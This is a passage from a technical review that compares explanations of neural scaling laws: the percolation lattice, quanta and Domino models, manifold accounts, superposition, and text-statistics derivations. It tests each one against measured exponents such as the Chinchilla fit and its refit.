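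$$n_k \propto k^{-r}, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha+1}{1 + c/D_f}$$

If $c/D_f$ is larger than $\alpha$, then $r$ is below 1 and the sum of $k^{-r}$ keeps growing as the list gets longer. The network learns each cluster well with only a few degrees of freedom and spends most of its capacity on reaching new ones. The number of clusters it reaches is proportional to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as in the quanta model. If $c/D_f$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a few large clusters absorb most of the capacity, and the loss falls as $N^{-c/D_f}$, as in the manifold account. The slower process determines the slope:

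$$\alpha_N = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{c}{D_f}\right)$$

Training examples can't be allocated in this way, because each cluster receives them in proportion to its size. As in Hutter's model, the clusters that random sampling misses leave a loss proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Errors on the clusters that it does reach add a term proportional to $D^{-c/D_f}$. Again the slower one wins:

$$\alpha_D = \min\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1},\ \frac{c}{D_f}\right)$$

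Brill recovers Hutter's result by treating each item as a cluster and letting $c/D_f$ grow without limit, so that one example is enough to learn a whole cluster. This unifies only the formulas, because Hutter's learner memorizes answers that don't generalize, and Brill's lattice leaves out the points that can only be memorized.

For lattices with six or more dimensions, Brill calculates that $\alpha = 1$ and $D_f = 4$, so only the type of learner is left to fit.

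| Learner | $c/D_f$ | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pieces ($c = 2$) | 0.5 | 0.5, limited by the fit within clusters | 0.5, a tie |
| ReLU network ($c = 4$) | 1 | 1, a tie | 0.5, limited by the number of clusters |

At a tie, the loss has extra logarithmic factors, which make the curve slightly shallower than the exponent alone would. For a ReLU network with ten million degrees of freedom, the slope of the loss against parameter count would be about 0.87 instead of 1.

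### The toy regressions

Brill tested the formulas on simulated clusters from a 100-dimensional lattice. Each dataset had 316 clusters of between 300 and 30 million points. The target values followed a random walk along the branches, so points a few steps apart had similar values. The learner predicted each value from the nearest training point in the same cluster, and moved the prediction towards the average if that point was far away. This nearest-neighbour regression is a constant-piece learner, with $c = 2$.

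Clusters differed in how many training points they needed before the loss began to fall. Brill corrected for this by fitting one constant per cluster, between 1 and about 20, and the predictions had no other free parameters. Among 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 degrees of freedom between the clusters, the best were close to the predicted allocation. Across 50 simulated datasets, the loss closely followed the predicted curves for both model size and amount of data.

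These results support the algebra but provide little evidence about neural networks. Brill gave the learner each point's cluster and the true distances along the branches, both of which a network would have to discover. The test also didn't cover $c = 4$, the case that applies to ReLU networks.

### Does a random lattice really give alpha = 1?

At the threshold, the number of clusters with $s$ points is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$. The probability that a random data point lies in a cluster of size $s$ or larger therefore falls as $s^{-1/2}$. Brill takes this probability to be proportional to the cluster's rank $k$, so cluster size is proportional to $k^{-2}$ and $\alpha = 1$.

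This step appears to be mistaken. A cluster's rank $k$ is the number of clusters at least as large as it is, not the share of points they contain. That number falls with cluster size $s$ as $s^{-3/2}$, so sizes should be proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) derives the $s^{-3/2}$ rule to generate data, but doesn't apply it to the earlier result.

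In a dataset of two million points generated by Brill and Carlson's rule, cluster sizes would fall as $k^{-2/3}$, and the 100 largest clusters would hold about 6% of the points. If sizes fell as $k^{-2}$, the top 100 would hold over 99%. An exponent of 2/3 corresponds to $\alpha = -1/3$, but the quanta derivation requires a positive $\alpha$. Under Brill and Carlson's rule, most of the data would lie in small clusters, so learning the largest ones would hardly reduce the loss, and the loss wouldn't follow the predicted power law.

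The toy regressions couldn't have revealed this because Brill grew each simulated cluster outwards from one starting point, which is equivalent to picking a random data point and keeping its whole cluster. A cluster's chance of being picked is then proportional to its size, and the sizes of clusters picked this way do fall as $k^{-2}$.

The competition between $\alpha$ and $c/D_f$ doesn't depend on this step, since it occurs for any list of clusters with a positive $\alpha$. But without this step, the lattice no longer explains why such a list should exist, and $\alpha$ is again an assumption, as it was for Michaud and colleagues.

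### The gap to language models

Even if $\alpha$ were 1, the predicted exponents would be 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data, far from the measured values. Brill compares them with the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.35 and 0.37.

To explain the exponent for parameters, Brill suggests that a network may have far fewer degrees of freedom than parameters. If the degrees of freedom grew in proportion to layer width, then in the Chinchilla family they would grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.387. The predicted exponent would then be 0.387, close to the measured value. Brill offers this as a conjecture, and it would need independent support, since a different rule for converting parameters to degrees of freedom would change the exponent.

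There is no similar conversion for data. At an exponent of 0.5, halving the excess loss takes 4 times as many examples, compared with about 6.5 times at 0.37 and 12 times at 0.28. Brill concludes that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data, but the gap between these exponents and 0.5 could equally mean that the theory is wrong. Because the theory describes an ideal learner, poor training can always explain an exponent below 0.5. Only an exponent clearly above 0.5 on randomly sampled data would contradict the theory.

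### Do real inputs look like a random lattice?

Brill defends the randomness assumption by arguing that a sentence's form is mostly arbitrary with respect to its meaning, since people can express the same thought in thousands of languages, in speech or in writing. Images have regularities such as translation symmetry, but Brill removes these from the lattice's axes beforehand.

The assumption fails when the input format already reflects the task. Brill's examples include tables of hand-chosen features and algorithmic tasks such as those Michaud and colleagues studied. The model therefore doesn't cover multitask sparse parity, the best-controlled experiment on quanta.

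Text raises a further problem because it isn't clear which inputs count as neighbours. If each axis is a position in a sentence and each value is an entry in a vocabulary, there is no reason to expect adjacent entries to require similar behaviour from the model. In a learned representation, similar inputs do lie close together, but only because training has arranged them by meaning, so the format is no longer arbitrary.

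A power law over a long range also requires the data to be very close to the threshold. If $p$ is below $p_c$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the power law holds only up to clusters of roughly $2/\varepsilon^2$ points, which is about 200 points if $p$ is 10% below the threshold and 20,000 if it is 1% below. Brill suggests that people select datasets near the threshold, because data far below it allow almost no generalization and data far above it have too many dimensions to learn efficiently. This might explain why datasets lie roughly near the threshold, but not why they would lie within about 1% of it.

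### Later work on percolation data

Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, uses the same lattice to predict what kinds of features networks should learn. Context features identify the cluster or subcluster an input belongs to, and component features give its position within the cluster. Surface features exploit regularities in the input format, which the randomness assumption rules out. Data below or at the threshold should need many context and component features, while data far above it should need only component features. The paper has no experiments and relies on a qualitative match with features other researchers had found in language models. Brill also acknowledges that all-or-nothing bonds are a simplification, since real concepts have more and less typical members, and suggests that bonds of varying strength would be more realistic.

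Brill and Carlson trained neural networks on percolation data. They placed the clusters in a 100-dimensional space and gave every cluster a hierarchy of subclusters, each with a random hidden value. Each point's target was the scaled sum of the hidden values of all the subclusters containing it.

On a single cluster of 200,000 points, the network and nearest-neighbour regression each explained 94% of the variance in the targets, while a linear model explained 51%. On a dataset with many clusters, the network explained 88%, nearest-neighbour regression 86% and the linear model 39%. A linear formula also recovered the hidden values more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw inputs. Brill and Carlson found no sign that the network built up the hierarchy layer by layer.

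The network therefore learned the hidden structure about as well as a good simple method, at least when every cluster had plenty of data. Brill and Carlson had removed all clusters with fewer than 500 points, which removed most of the long tail. They also didn't measure how the loss changed with the size of the network or the dataset, so neither paper tests the predicted exponents on neural networks.

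## Do measured scaling exponents favour one explanation?

Brill's predicted exponents were far from those of language models, but the other accounts also predict exponents. One measured exponent can't test any of them, because each account has a free parameter, the frequency exponent $\alpha$ or the dimension $d$, that can be set to match it. Two measured exponents are more useful, since the same value of $\alpha$ or $d$ has to fit both.

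| Account | $\alpha_N$ | $\alpha_D$ | $\alpha_S$ | Relation between $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta model | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$ |
| Domino model | $\alpha$ | same as $\alpha_S$ if the data are seen once | $\alpha$ | equal if the data are seen once |
| Manifold, straight pieces | $4/d$ | $4/d$ | no prediction | equal |
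| Manifold, constant pieces (Havrilla and Liao) | $2/d$ | $2/(2+d)$ | no prediction | $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$ |
| Memorizing learner, unlimited table | no prediction | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | none |
| Memorizing learner, $w \times w$ grid | $c/2$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | no prediction | none, because $c$ depends on the learning algorithm |

The quanta model makes the riskiest prediction, that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent.

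### The Chinchilla exponents before and after the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues varied both model size and data, and their formula includes a floor on the loss, so their exponents are a natural test of the explanations. Their models saw each token only once, so more data also meant more training steps. The quanta model gives the same exponent for data and training steps.

The original exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, close to the quanta relation, which predicts 0.25 for data. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the relation predicts 0.26 for data. With an exponent of 0.26, halving the excess loss from limited data would take more than twice as much data as with 0.37.

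Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the losses of 245 runs from a published plot. The original optimizer had stopped too early because the fitting code averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the remaining gradient small enough to satisfy the stopping rule. Rounding added to the problem, because an error of 0.005 in the data exponent changes the data term by about 12% at 100 billion tokens.

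The exponent could move this far because a smaller exponent can compensate for a lower floor in the fit. A lower floor leaves more excess loss at the largest scales, so the remaining curve looks shallower. The original fit had a floor of 1.69 nats and the refit 1.82, and the refit's data exponent is about a third larger. Yet between a billion and a trillion tokens, the floor plus the data term differs by less than 0.08 nats between the two fits.

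Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the same reconstructed data with both exponents fixed at 1/3 and got an intermediate floor of 1.76 nats. They argue that general properties of language models set both exponents to 1/3 whatever the data, and they count 0.28 and 0.37 as close to that value. When they let the exponents vary and split model size into width and depth, the data exponent was 0.34. They also fitted 324 runs from Farseer, a separately designed family of models.

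| Fit | $\alpha_N$ | Measured $\alpha_D$ | $\alpha_D$ predicted by the quanta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Farseer, fitted by Liu and Gore | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |

In three of the four fits, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which the basic quanta model rules out. The exception is the fit with the known error. The Kaplan exponents are the weakest evidence, since both would rise by an unknown amount if the fit included a loss floor.

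### Does the Domino model rescue the quanta account?

In the Domino model, loss falls with the same exponent in training steps as in parameters. The Chinchilla models saw each token once, so the Domino model predicts that their data exponent equals their parameter exponent, 0.35, which is close to the refitted value of 0.37.

This is a much better match, but the Domino model needs large gaps between the frequencies of successive skills, which a long list of skills with $\alpha = 0.35$ doesn't have. With Adam, the kind of optimizer most language models use, Liu and colleagues mostly found exponents between the quanta and Domino predictions. For $\alpha = 0.35$ that range is 0.26 to 0.35, so a measured exponent of 0.37 would be just above it.

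This fix also makes the account harder to test. Ren and colleagues' formula for a fixed learning rate gives 0.52 for the same $\alpha$, and if any value from 0.26 to 0.52 is acceptable depending on the optimizer, the relation between the exponents can hardly fail. If the two exponents are equal, the skill list also predicts the same relation as the manifold account with straight pieces.

The relation can also fail when the skills are discrete, as it did for training steps in multitask sparse parity. So the Chinchilla refit is evidence against the rules that convert data and steps into a number of quanta, but much weaker evidence against the idea that networks learn a list of skills.

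### A check that doesn't need the floor

The best way to divide computing power between parameters and data gives a separate test. The loss floor is the same for every model size, so it doesn't affect which size does best with a given amount of computing power.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size $N$ times dataset size $D$. In the quanta model, compute is wasted when the parameters allow for many more quanta than the data does, or the reverse. A model needs parameters in proportion to $n$ to hold $n$ quanta, and data in proportion to $n^{\alpha+1}$ to learn them. The best dataset size therefore grows as $N^{\alpha+1}$, and the best model size grows as compute to the power $1/(\alpha+2)$, which is 0.43 for $\alpha = 0.35$. With ten times the compute, the best model is 2.7 times larger and is trained on 3.8 times as much data.

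Hoffmann and colleagues found that when training compute grows tenfold, model size and training data should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. Liu and Gore grouped the Chinchilla and Farseer runs by compute and located the best model size in each group. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.51 for Chinchilla and 0.52 for Farseer, which agrees with equal scaling exponents for model size and data and disagrees with the basic quanta model. The evidence is moderate, because the two predictions for the best model size diverge by less than a factor of two over the range of the Chinchilla runs, only seven groups gave a usable minimum, and the curve that Liu and Gore fitted within each group assumed exponents of 1/3.

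### Exponents from other studies

Michaud and colleagues compared their relation with exponents from many earlier papers, using a literature review by Pablo Villalobos. In one large set, measured by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020, most data exponents were below the parameter exponents, as the quanta model predicts. But the points were widely scattered and did not cluster along the predicted line. Some papers measured scaling with training steps and others with dataset size, so the exponents aren't all directly comparable. Michaud and colleagues called the results "too messy" to support or contradict their model. They noted that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to fitting their relation than to being equal, which is true of the original fit but not of the refit.

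They also measured exponents for the Pythia models. With a parameter exponent of 0.083, the quanta model predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps. The measured values were lower, between 0.037 and 0.06, which is the opposite of the mismatch for Chinchilla. The Domino model's prediction of 0.083 is even further off.

Liu and Gore measured the Pythia training curves differently and got exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. They subtracted a separate final loss for each model, replaced the number of steps with the running sum of the learning rates to account for changes in the learning rate, and tested on different text. The same models can thus have a training exponent of about 0.05 or about 0.34, depending on such choices. Neither figure is wrong, but it must be clear which one a theory predicts. The quanta formula describes the loss above the floor of a network large enough that its size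 doesn't limit what it learns, and neither measurement matches that description exactly.

### How parameters and data combine

Each account so far assumes that one resource is limited and the other plentiful. In practice both matter, so a theory also needs a law for how the loss $L(N, D)$ depends on the two together.

The simplest version of the quanta explanation assumes a strict bottleneck, in which a network learns as many quanta as its size or its data allows, whichever is fewer. Two networks of different sizes would then have the same loss on the same data until the smaller one reached its capacity. But Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with less data.

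Chinchilla's formula goes to the other extreme and adds the two losses. The gain from more data is then the same for a tiny network as for a huge one. Between these lies a law with one exponent outside the sum:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{D^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The expression in brackets is the inverse of the number of quanta learned. It reduces to the quanta model's parameter law when data are unlimited and to its data law when parameters are unlimited.

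The worked case with $\alpha = 0.5$, where each quantum takes 1,000 parameters and 100 examples, shows how the three forms differ. Suppose the dataset grows from 260,000 examples, enough to teach 100 quanta, to 17 million, enough for 1,600. The loss should then fall by the following amounts, in nats:

| Parameters | Room for quanta | Strict bottleneck | One exponent outside the sum | Sum of two terms |
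|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 400,000 | 400 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| 1.6 million | 1,600 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.057 |

An experiment that trains small and large networks on the same few datasets can tell these forms apart.

### Training repeatedly on limited text

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained transformers of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million tokens of web text. In the best runs, the models went through the text 16 to 64 times. To prevent overfitting, the researchers used unusually strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. They tuned the number of passes, the weight decay and the learning rate separately for each of the 20 combinations of model size and text length, so each loss approximates the best that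 a model of that size can reach on that text. This setting is close to the one the quanta model's data rule describes, because repeating a text doesn't add new examples of rare skills.

The benefit of more text grew with model size. In the best-fitting formula, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. The fitted Chinchilla formula misses this trend, giving 0.35 for every size. The results also don't fit a strict bottleneck, where only size or only data limits the loss at any one time. Quadrupling the text helped the smallest model about as much as making it twenty times larger would have.

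Xu and colleagues compared four formulas. One was Chinchilla's and another was the quanta law with its exponent outside the sum. The third was a formula that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023, which adjusts Chinchilla's for repeated text. Their own, SoftQ, adds a constant $\rho$ to the quanta law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{D^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

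A very large $\rho$ gives the strict bottleneck, and $\rho = 1$ gives the quanta law. If $\rho = \alpha$, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula is a sum of two terms, like Chinchilla's but with the quanta exponents.

They tested the formulas on all 20 results, on the five 400-million-token results after fitting only to the smaller datasets, and on a separate set of runs by Konwoo Kim and colleagues. The table gives the typical error in nats.

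| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Prediction for 400 million tokens | Runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law had about half the error of the Chinchilla formula and used one fewer constant. The Chinchilla formula's largest error in the prediction test was for the smallest model, whose loss it predicted 0.06 nats too low, because in that formula extra text lowers the loss of small models as much as that of large ones.

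The choice of formula changes the estimated benefit of a training method. Xu and colleagues also tested an extra training objective with randomly masked inputs, and used each formula to estimate how much text would be needed for the same improvement without it. For 200 million tokens, the estimate was 1.06 times as much text with Chinchilla's formula, 1.34 times with SoftQ and 1.47 times with the quanta law.

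This is good evidence that parameters and data interact, and it favours the quanta law over a plain sum. It also counts against the memorizing learner with a limited grid, at least in its rough form, because that learner's error is the sum of a data term and a memory term. It is weaker evidence that quanta exist, because in Havrilla and Liao's manifold theory the error from limited data is roughly $N/D$, which also grows with model size. The comparison doesn't test the relation $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$, because the quanta law and SoftQ both assume it. Muennighoff's formula lets size and data interact and leaves the data exponent free, but it models the interaction differently, so its larger error doesn't show whether the relation holds.

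The fitted constants are a bigger problem for a literal reading. If $\alpha$ describes how often each skill is needed in language, it should be about the same in both sets of runs, especially since Xu and colleagues used web text that Kim's group had prepared. But SoftQ gave $\alpha = 0.14$ on Xu's runs and 0.59 on Kim's. Halving the excess loss takes about 130 times as many parameters at 0.14 and about 3 times as many at 0.59.

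The floor is again part of the reason, since it was 0.31 nats in the first fit and 2.44 in the second. In the prediction test, the fitted floor was practically zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough text could predict the web perfectly. That fit still predicted the 400-million-token losses with a typical error of 0.006 nats. So a formula can forecast well for a dataset a third larger than any in the fit, even if its floor and exponent are badly wrong. The experiments were also small by current standards, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and the range of data was narrow.

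### AlphaZero and games with the wrong frequencies

Changing the frequencies would be a more direct test than comparing exponents, and board games allow something close to that. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros studied AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself.

Positions in such games follow Zipf's law because the possible games form a tree. If players always choose at random among ten moves, there are ten positions after one move, each reached in a tenth of games, and a hundred after two, each reached in a hundredth. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by ten and divides their frequency by ten, so frequency falls roughly as one over rank.

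Neumann and Gros found that the networks reduced their error on positions in order of frequency, even though the common positions come early in the game and are harder to evaluate than those near the end. This order matches the quanta model's prediction and is some evidence that frequency outweighs difficulty.

In some games, larger networks didn't play better. These games had unusual frequency curves, in which endgame positions were among the most common. This can happen because few positions are possible once few pieces are left. Neumann and Gros present evidence that the larger networks focused more on these less important positions and became worse at the important early ones.

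The failure makes sense if networks learn what is frequent, since the frequent positions in a game aren't always the ones that decide who wins, whereas a language model is judged by its loss, for which frequent cases matter most by definition. But the finding is a correlation across a few games that also differ in other ways, and a game position isn't a quantum. A memorizing learner would also master common positions first, and so would a fixed-feature learner whose strongest components come from common inputs. The AlphaZero results therefore support the role of frequency, but they don't distinguish the quanta account from the memorization account, because both include it.

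### How much an exponent can identify

Suppose that the best estimate for language is 1/3 for both parameters and data, as Liu and Gore claim. Each account can turn these values into a statement about the data:

| Account | If $\alpha_N = 1/3$ | If $\alpha_D = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta model | use frequencies fall as $k^{-1.33}$ | use frequencies fall as $k^{-1.5}$ |
| Memorizing learner, unlimited table | no statement | item frequencies fall as $k^{-1.5}$ |
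| Manifold, straight pieces | $d = 12$ | $d = 12$ |
| Manifold, constant pieces | $d = 6$ | $d = 4$ |
| Fixed exponents (Liu and Gore) | no statement | no statement |

Only the manifold account with straight pieces gets the same answer from both columns without further assumptions. This favours it only slightly, because the agreement comes from its prediction of equal exponents. The Domino model makes the same prediction, and so does an account in which the data don't affect the exponents. The dimension of 12 isn't independently confirmed, since published estimates for text range from about 5 to above 90.

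Every row has the same problem. No one has listed the quanta or memorized items in language and measured their frequencies, so $k^{-1.33}$ and $k^{-1.5}$ are inferred only from the exponents they are supposed to explain. Researchers have avoided this circularity by deriving data exponents from the statistics of text, but that approach does not rely on any of the three mechanisms.

Exponents can still rule out particular versions of an explanation. The corrected Chinchilla fit and the Farseer runs both suggest that the data exponent is at least as large as the parameter exponent. If this holds reliably, it rules out the basic quanta rule for data and Havrilla and Liao's version of the manifold theory. Ruling out discrete skills altogether would require evidence on whether the loss on individual examples falls in steps, which can't be seen in the average loss.

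## Can power laws arise without any of the three mechanisms?

In all three accounts, the power law comes from the data, which either follow a Zipf distribution or lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions. If a network's loss follows a power law on data with neither property, there must be another cause, which may also operate in language models.

### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues built such data from graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A walker starts at a random node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. The sequence of nodes it visits serves as text, with each node as a token, and a transformer learns to predict the next token. The next node depends only on the current one, so the task is to learn a table of which nodes follow which. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so there is no obvious data manifold either.

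The main experiment used an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being neighbours. It had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, or about 13 neighbours per node. The walker visits each node in proportion to its number of neighbours and then chooses evenly among them, so all 106,584 possible moves are equally common. With no long tail, the memorizing learner's error would fall exponentially. Under a quanta model with one quantum per move, the loss would drop suddenly, because the network would meet the threshold for every move at about the same time.

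The excess loss of two-layer transformers nevertheless fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. For parameters, the power-law fit had about 7 times less squared error than an exponential fit, and for data it had about 24 times less.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | $\alpha_N$ | $\alpha_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 8,192 | 53,292 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
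| Erdős–Rényi, some moves likelier than others | 8,192 | 53,292 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Barabási–Albert | 8,192 | 49,131 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 50,000 | 2 million | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Word pairs from web text | about 50,000 | 33 million | 0.98 | 0.55 |

In a Barabási–Albert graph, new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours, so the number of neighbours per node follows a power law. Using this graph made little difference to the exponents, and the fit for parameters was slightly worse.

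Sampling noise can explain a power law in the amount of data. For example, a learner that estimates $K$ free probabilities by counting into a fixed table has an excess loss of about $K/(2D)$ nats after $D$ tokens. On the main graph $K$ is 98,392, the number of possible moves minus one per node, because the probabilities at each node must add up to 1. Counting moves would give an excess loss of about $49{,}000/D$, or 0.005 nats after ten million tokens. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is shallower than the exponent of 1 from counting. A learner that knew all neighbours were equally likely would do even better than counting, since it would need to see each move only once. The slope therefore depends at least partly on how transformers learn, not only on how hard the data are.

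The parameter exponent has no such explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that larger networks reach a given loss in fewer steps, and suggest that good parameter settings become easier to find as a network grows. They add that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law in parameters, because small networks often fail to find a solution they could represent. A power law might also develop in the network's activations during training, even if the data have none.

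The results have some weaknesses. The fitted exponents depended on the range of sizes used, and the random-graph results needed careful tuning of the learning rate. On the largest graph, the power law's advantage over an exponential shrank to about 8 times for data and 3 times for parameters.

To connect the graphs to language, Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same kind of network on four increasingly realistic types of text: word pairs, text from a one-layer transformer, text from a two-layer transformer, and real web pages. The parameter exponents were 0.98, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. Nearly all of the drop comes between word pairs and the one-layer transformer's text, although the researchers describe it as a steady decline with complexity.

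These experiments refute the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They don't refute the three accounts of language, which has a long tail that the random graphs lack and a shallower slope than most of them produce. (A random graph also has no description much shorter than its list of edges, so the task has no compact algorithm.)

### Too many features for the width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a cause for the dependence of loss on network size. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in activations with at most a few thousand dimensions. It can do this through superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, with some interference between them.

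Their toy model adapts one from the AI company Anthropic. Each data point is a list of $n$ features, most of them zero. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and when active its strength is a random number between 0 and 2. A network of width $m$ compresses the list into $m$ numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Each feature has a direction in the $m$-dimensional space, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

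Under weak superposition, the network gives the $m$ most common features directions at right angles to one another and ignores the rest. The loss is then

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} p_i$$

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. This is the quanta derivation with features instead of quanta, so if $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$.

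Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but their directions overlap. When feature $j$ is active, the reconstruction of feature $i$ includes an unwanted signal equal to the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ between their directions, and the loss contains the square of that overlap.

Geometry limits how small these squares can be. Put the overlaps of $\nu$ directions of length 1 into a $\nu \times \nu$ table, with ones on the diagonal. Since the directions lie in $m$ dimensions, the table has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to $\nu$. The squares of all entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when each eigenvalue is $\nu/m$. The sum is therefore at least $\nu^2/m$. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the remaining $\nu(\nu-1)$ entries gives

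$$\text{average squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{if } \nu \gg m$$

Random directions come close to this limit. For 50,000 features, the limit is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000 dimensions. Doubling the width roughly halves the interference, however common or rare the features are.

Liu and colleagues tested both cases with 10,240 features. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the directions of rare features to nothing, while a reversed version pushes every direction towards length 1. They also varied whether the feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for all three kinds of frequencies. Under weak superposition, it followed a power law only when the frequencies did. However, when the frequencies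 fell steeply enough, the exponent depended on them even under strong superposition, and was about twice the one for weak superposition.

They then examined four families of openly available language models. They report that all four show strong superposition and that loss falls as a power of width, with an exponent close to 1. The toy model has no transformer layers, so it covers only the part of the loss that comes from limited room for features. Width and depth also grow together in most model families, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to width alone.

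A transformer with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ has $N \approx 12m^2\ell$ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, $N$ grows as $m^3$, so a loss proportional to $1/m$ falls as $N^{-1/3}$, close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 or 0.35. If only the width grows, $N$ grows at most as $m^2$, so the exponent should be at least 0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of different widths on web text and found an exponent of 0.35 with the standard rules for setting initial parameters and learning rates, and 0.50 with another set of rules. Only the second result reaches the predicted range, though the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

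Strong superposition adds a cause that the three accounts lack. It also conflicts with a literal reading of the quanta model, because the network represents every feature to some degree and the loss comes from overlap between those representations rather than from missing features. It makes no prediction about data.

### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues address the data exponent, and derive it from two statistics of text. One measures how much a longer context helps. Let $H_n$ be the uncertainty about the next token, in nats, that remains for an ideal predictor that sees the previous $n$ tokens. They assume that it falls towards its limit $H_\infty$ as a power law:

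$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

Wilhelm Hilberg proposed a law of this type for text in 1990.

The other statistic measures how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues use a table that gives, for each pair of vocabulary entries, how often the second appears $n$ tokens after the first, minus how often this would happen by chance. They assume that the table's largest singular value, which measures its strongest pattern, shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$.

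A network can learn to use a token $n$ places back only if the correlation stands out from the noise in its training data. Frequencies estimated from $D$ tokens have errors of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so the correlation is detectable if

$$n^{-\beta} > D^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{that is, if } n < n^* = D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

up to constant factors. If the network makes good use of everything within this horizon $n^*$, its loss is close to $H_{n^*}$, and

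$$L - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}, \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

On TinyStories, where $\beta$ is 0.88, ten times more data lengthens the horizon about 3.7 times and removes about a third of the excess loss.

The derivation requires the network to master the text within its horizon faster than the horizon grows. Otherwise, the slower process sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the condition held. They expect the condition to fail for shallow networks and fixed-feature learners.

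They measured $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens. Counting can't give $\gamma$, because there are too many possible contexts, so they trained language models and recorded the loss at each context length $n$. That loss can't be lower than $H_n$, and for short contexts it levelled off as they added data. Several kinds of network, including one that isn't a transformer, gave consistent values. To measure the data exponent, they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. They checked that larger models didn't lower the loss, to make sure that only data limited it.

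| | TinyStories | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted $\alpha_D$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed $\alpha_D$, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed $\alpha_D$, all datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

The observed ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The predictions match them well, and the formula has no adjustable constant like $\alpha$ in the quanta model. On TinyStories, though, the observed exponent drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets, until its confidence interval barely overlaps with the prediction.

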